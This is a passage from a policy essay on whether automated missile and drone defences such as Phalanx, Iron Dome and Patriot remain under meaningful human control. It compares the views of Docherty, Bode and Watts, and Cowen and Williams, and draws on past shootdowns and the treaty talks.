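Docherty nevertheless concludes that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". She reasons that they work within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. A final treaty would probably not restrict them, though states could examine them during negotiations.

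This position follows from the Campaign's main objection, which is to machines reducing people to data and deciding to kill them. Shooting down an incoming missile violates no one's dignity and saves lives. The position also has a practical advantage, since few navies would support a treaty that took away their last defence against missiles.

The human override is the weakest of Docherty's reasons, because an operator who has 4 seconds can rarely use it well. Docherty's own standard requires time to deliberate, which 4 seconds doesn't allow. The Campaign could answer that the crew deliberated when it set the limits, but in that case the override adds little.

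Bode and Watts also support a treaty, but think the Campaign has been too lenient on air defence. They argue that decades of automation have turned operators from controllers into supervisors with a minimal yet "impossibly complex" role. Operators do little while the machine works, but must recognise its rare failures within seconds. They conclude that human control has become meaningless in some situations.

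Under one proposal, control counts as meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets and where it is weak, knows enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's choice. Its proponents want international law to make these conditions binding. An operator who does not meet them but is formally responsible may take the blame for a design failure.

Bode and Watts draw their evidence from five shootdowns: Iran Air 655, Flight 752, the two Patriot losses, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. They chose these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often supervision fails. In several of them a person decided to fire, which makes them weaker evidence against automatic fire. Bode and Watts would reply that automation shapes what operators know when they decide. That argument is persuasive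 for the Tornado, but less so for the *Vincennes*, whose computer had the right data.

They also argue that by using these weapons for decades, states have quietly accepted a small human role as normal, and that this undermines the talks on a treaty. As an example, they cite a 1987 American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal fire. Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley wrote that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

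Article 36's *Autonomous weapons memo for CCW* (2013) already contained the idea that old weapons shape the rules for new ones, calling the treatment of existing weapons "critical guidance" for emerging ones. The American exemption for supervised defences grew between 2012 and 2023 to include uncrewed boats, which also fits this idea but doesn't prove that ship guns caused the change.

The Campaign's own material shows how easily people overlook air defence. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force in response to sensor data, without direct human approval. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition. Yet the same page says there are no verified reports of anyone using a weapon that chooses its target, and when and where to attack, without human approval. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx attacked this way in 1991, and so have Patriot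 batteries in automatic mode.

### Whether control has to come at the moment of firing

People who defend supervised fire usually argue that humans exercise control by setting the weapon's limits in advance. PBS's *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger* gives the basic reason, which is that Phalanx and Iron Dome make up for the time people need to analyse data and decide whether to fire. A captain who spends ten minutes clearing the airspace exercises more judgement than an operator who has four seconds to press a button. Waiting for that operator can also kill people. Thirty-seven sailors died on the *Stark* while its gun was in standby.

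Their critics accept part of this. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) lists control over where a weapon is used, for how long and against what targets among the duties a treaty should impose. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), many states at the UN talks also counted limits on time and area as elements of human control. The two sides disagree over whether such limits are enough by themselves.

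Article 36's memo discusses a sensor-fused shell, which flies to an area its user has chosen, searches for something like the heat of a vehicle's engine, and homes in on it. The user controls where the shell searches, and the search is over quickly. A ship's gun can stay on automatic for weeks while the ship moves, so the people who set its limits know much less about what it will encounter than the shell's user does.

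Bode and Watts consider control at the point of use decisive because limits set beforehand can't respond to a damaged jet that comes back too low. But if the operator has only 4 seconds to recognise the jet, requiring control at that moment doesn't make the operator able to exercise it. The choice is then between accepting the preset limits as the form of control and not using the weapon automatically in that situation.

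Cowen and Williams offer a third answer, letting control vary with the situation. Except when there is almost no time available, they favour "management by consent", or approval mode, because it keeps people engaged. Their main concern is hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They describe their questions as still open and propose modelling and experiments rather than reporting results.

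This suits the time available for a decision quite well. A system could ask for approval to shoot at the drone that leaves 59 seconds, and fire on its own at the missile that leaves 4. But if the weapon fires when a request for approval goes unanswered and time runs out, the operator has only a veto. The crew also has to know in advance what the weapon will do for each kind of target, or the varying mode becomes a new source of mode confusion.

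Wilson and colleagues suggest checking claims of human oversight by asking who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They are writing about AI decision systems in general, where they think the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without evidence. Applied to a gun, their questions help separate two claims that official statements tend to combine: that people control the conditions for firing, and that they can stop a particular shot. A navy may truthfully say that its captain controls where and when the gun can fire, even though nobody on board can realistically stop a particular shot. If the navy admits this limitation, outsiders have more reason to examine how carefully the captain sets the conditions for firing.

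### Whether the targets are only munitions

Docherty's argument that these weapons target munitions rather than people is strong for mortar shells but weaker for other targets. In surface mode, Phalanx can fire at boats with people on board. The argument also describes only what a crew intends to hit, and software errors can make a weapon hit something else. Patriot was defending against missiles when it killed three aircrew.

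The argument therefore depends on how well the sensor separates munitions from aircraft with people in them. A gun that fires automatically at falling mortar shells can easily tell the two apart, but one that fires at any low object flying at 300 m/s could also fire on a jet, unless the gun's crew has cleared the area of jets.

The test is different for drones because many possible mistakes kill nobody. If an automatic gun shoots down a farmer's survey drone, the farmer loses equipment, though falling shells can still hurt someone. Automatic fire may therefore be easier to justify against objects that are certainly too small to carry a person, provided the weapon doesn't endanger anyone behind or below them. Large attack drones are a harder case because a light aircraft can fly at a similar speed and height and could be mistaken for one.

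### From the open sea to drones near civilians

Fast missiles, airspace the crew can often clear, and water that catches stray shells all favour supervised fire at sea. Few of these conditions hold when a single drone approaches a base near a town, so a good record at sea would be weak evidence that supervision works for a gun beside an airport.

Recent incidents, such as the disputed Danish shooting in 2025 and the laser shot at an American border agency's drone in 2026, suggest that identification is a bigger difficulty than speed. An automatic weapon with the same information would have had the same problem, and no one would have had the chance to check the target by telephone.

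Swarm attacks are the best argument for using the naval practice on land, especially if the airport has closed and people have taken shelter. But they give little support for leaving the gun on automatic after the raid, when the airport has reopened and a single drone hovers over the fence.

Bode and Watts want states to open current practice to scrutiny, and they name counter-drone systems among the weapons that need study. Such scrutiny would require militaries to disclose, for each engagement, at least the control mode, the type of target and the time available.

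A treaty is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) repeated the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, but the review conference in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of expert work. Meanwhile, armies are buying counter-drone weapons and writing the rules for operating them. Those rules may become the precedent that Bode and Watts warned about.
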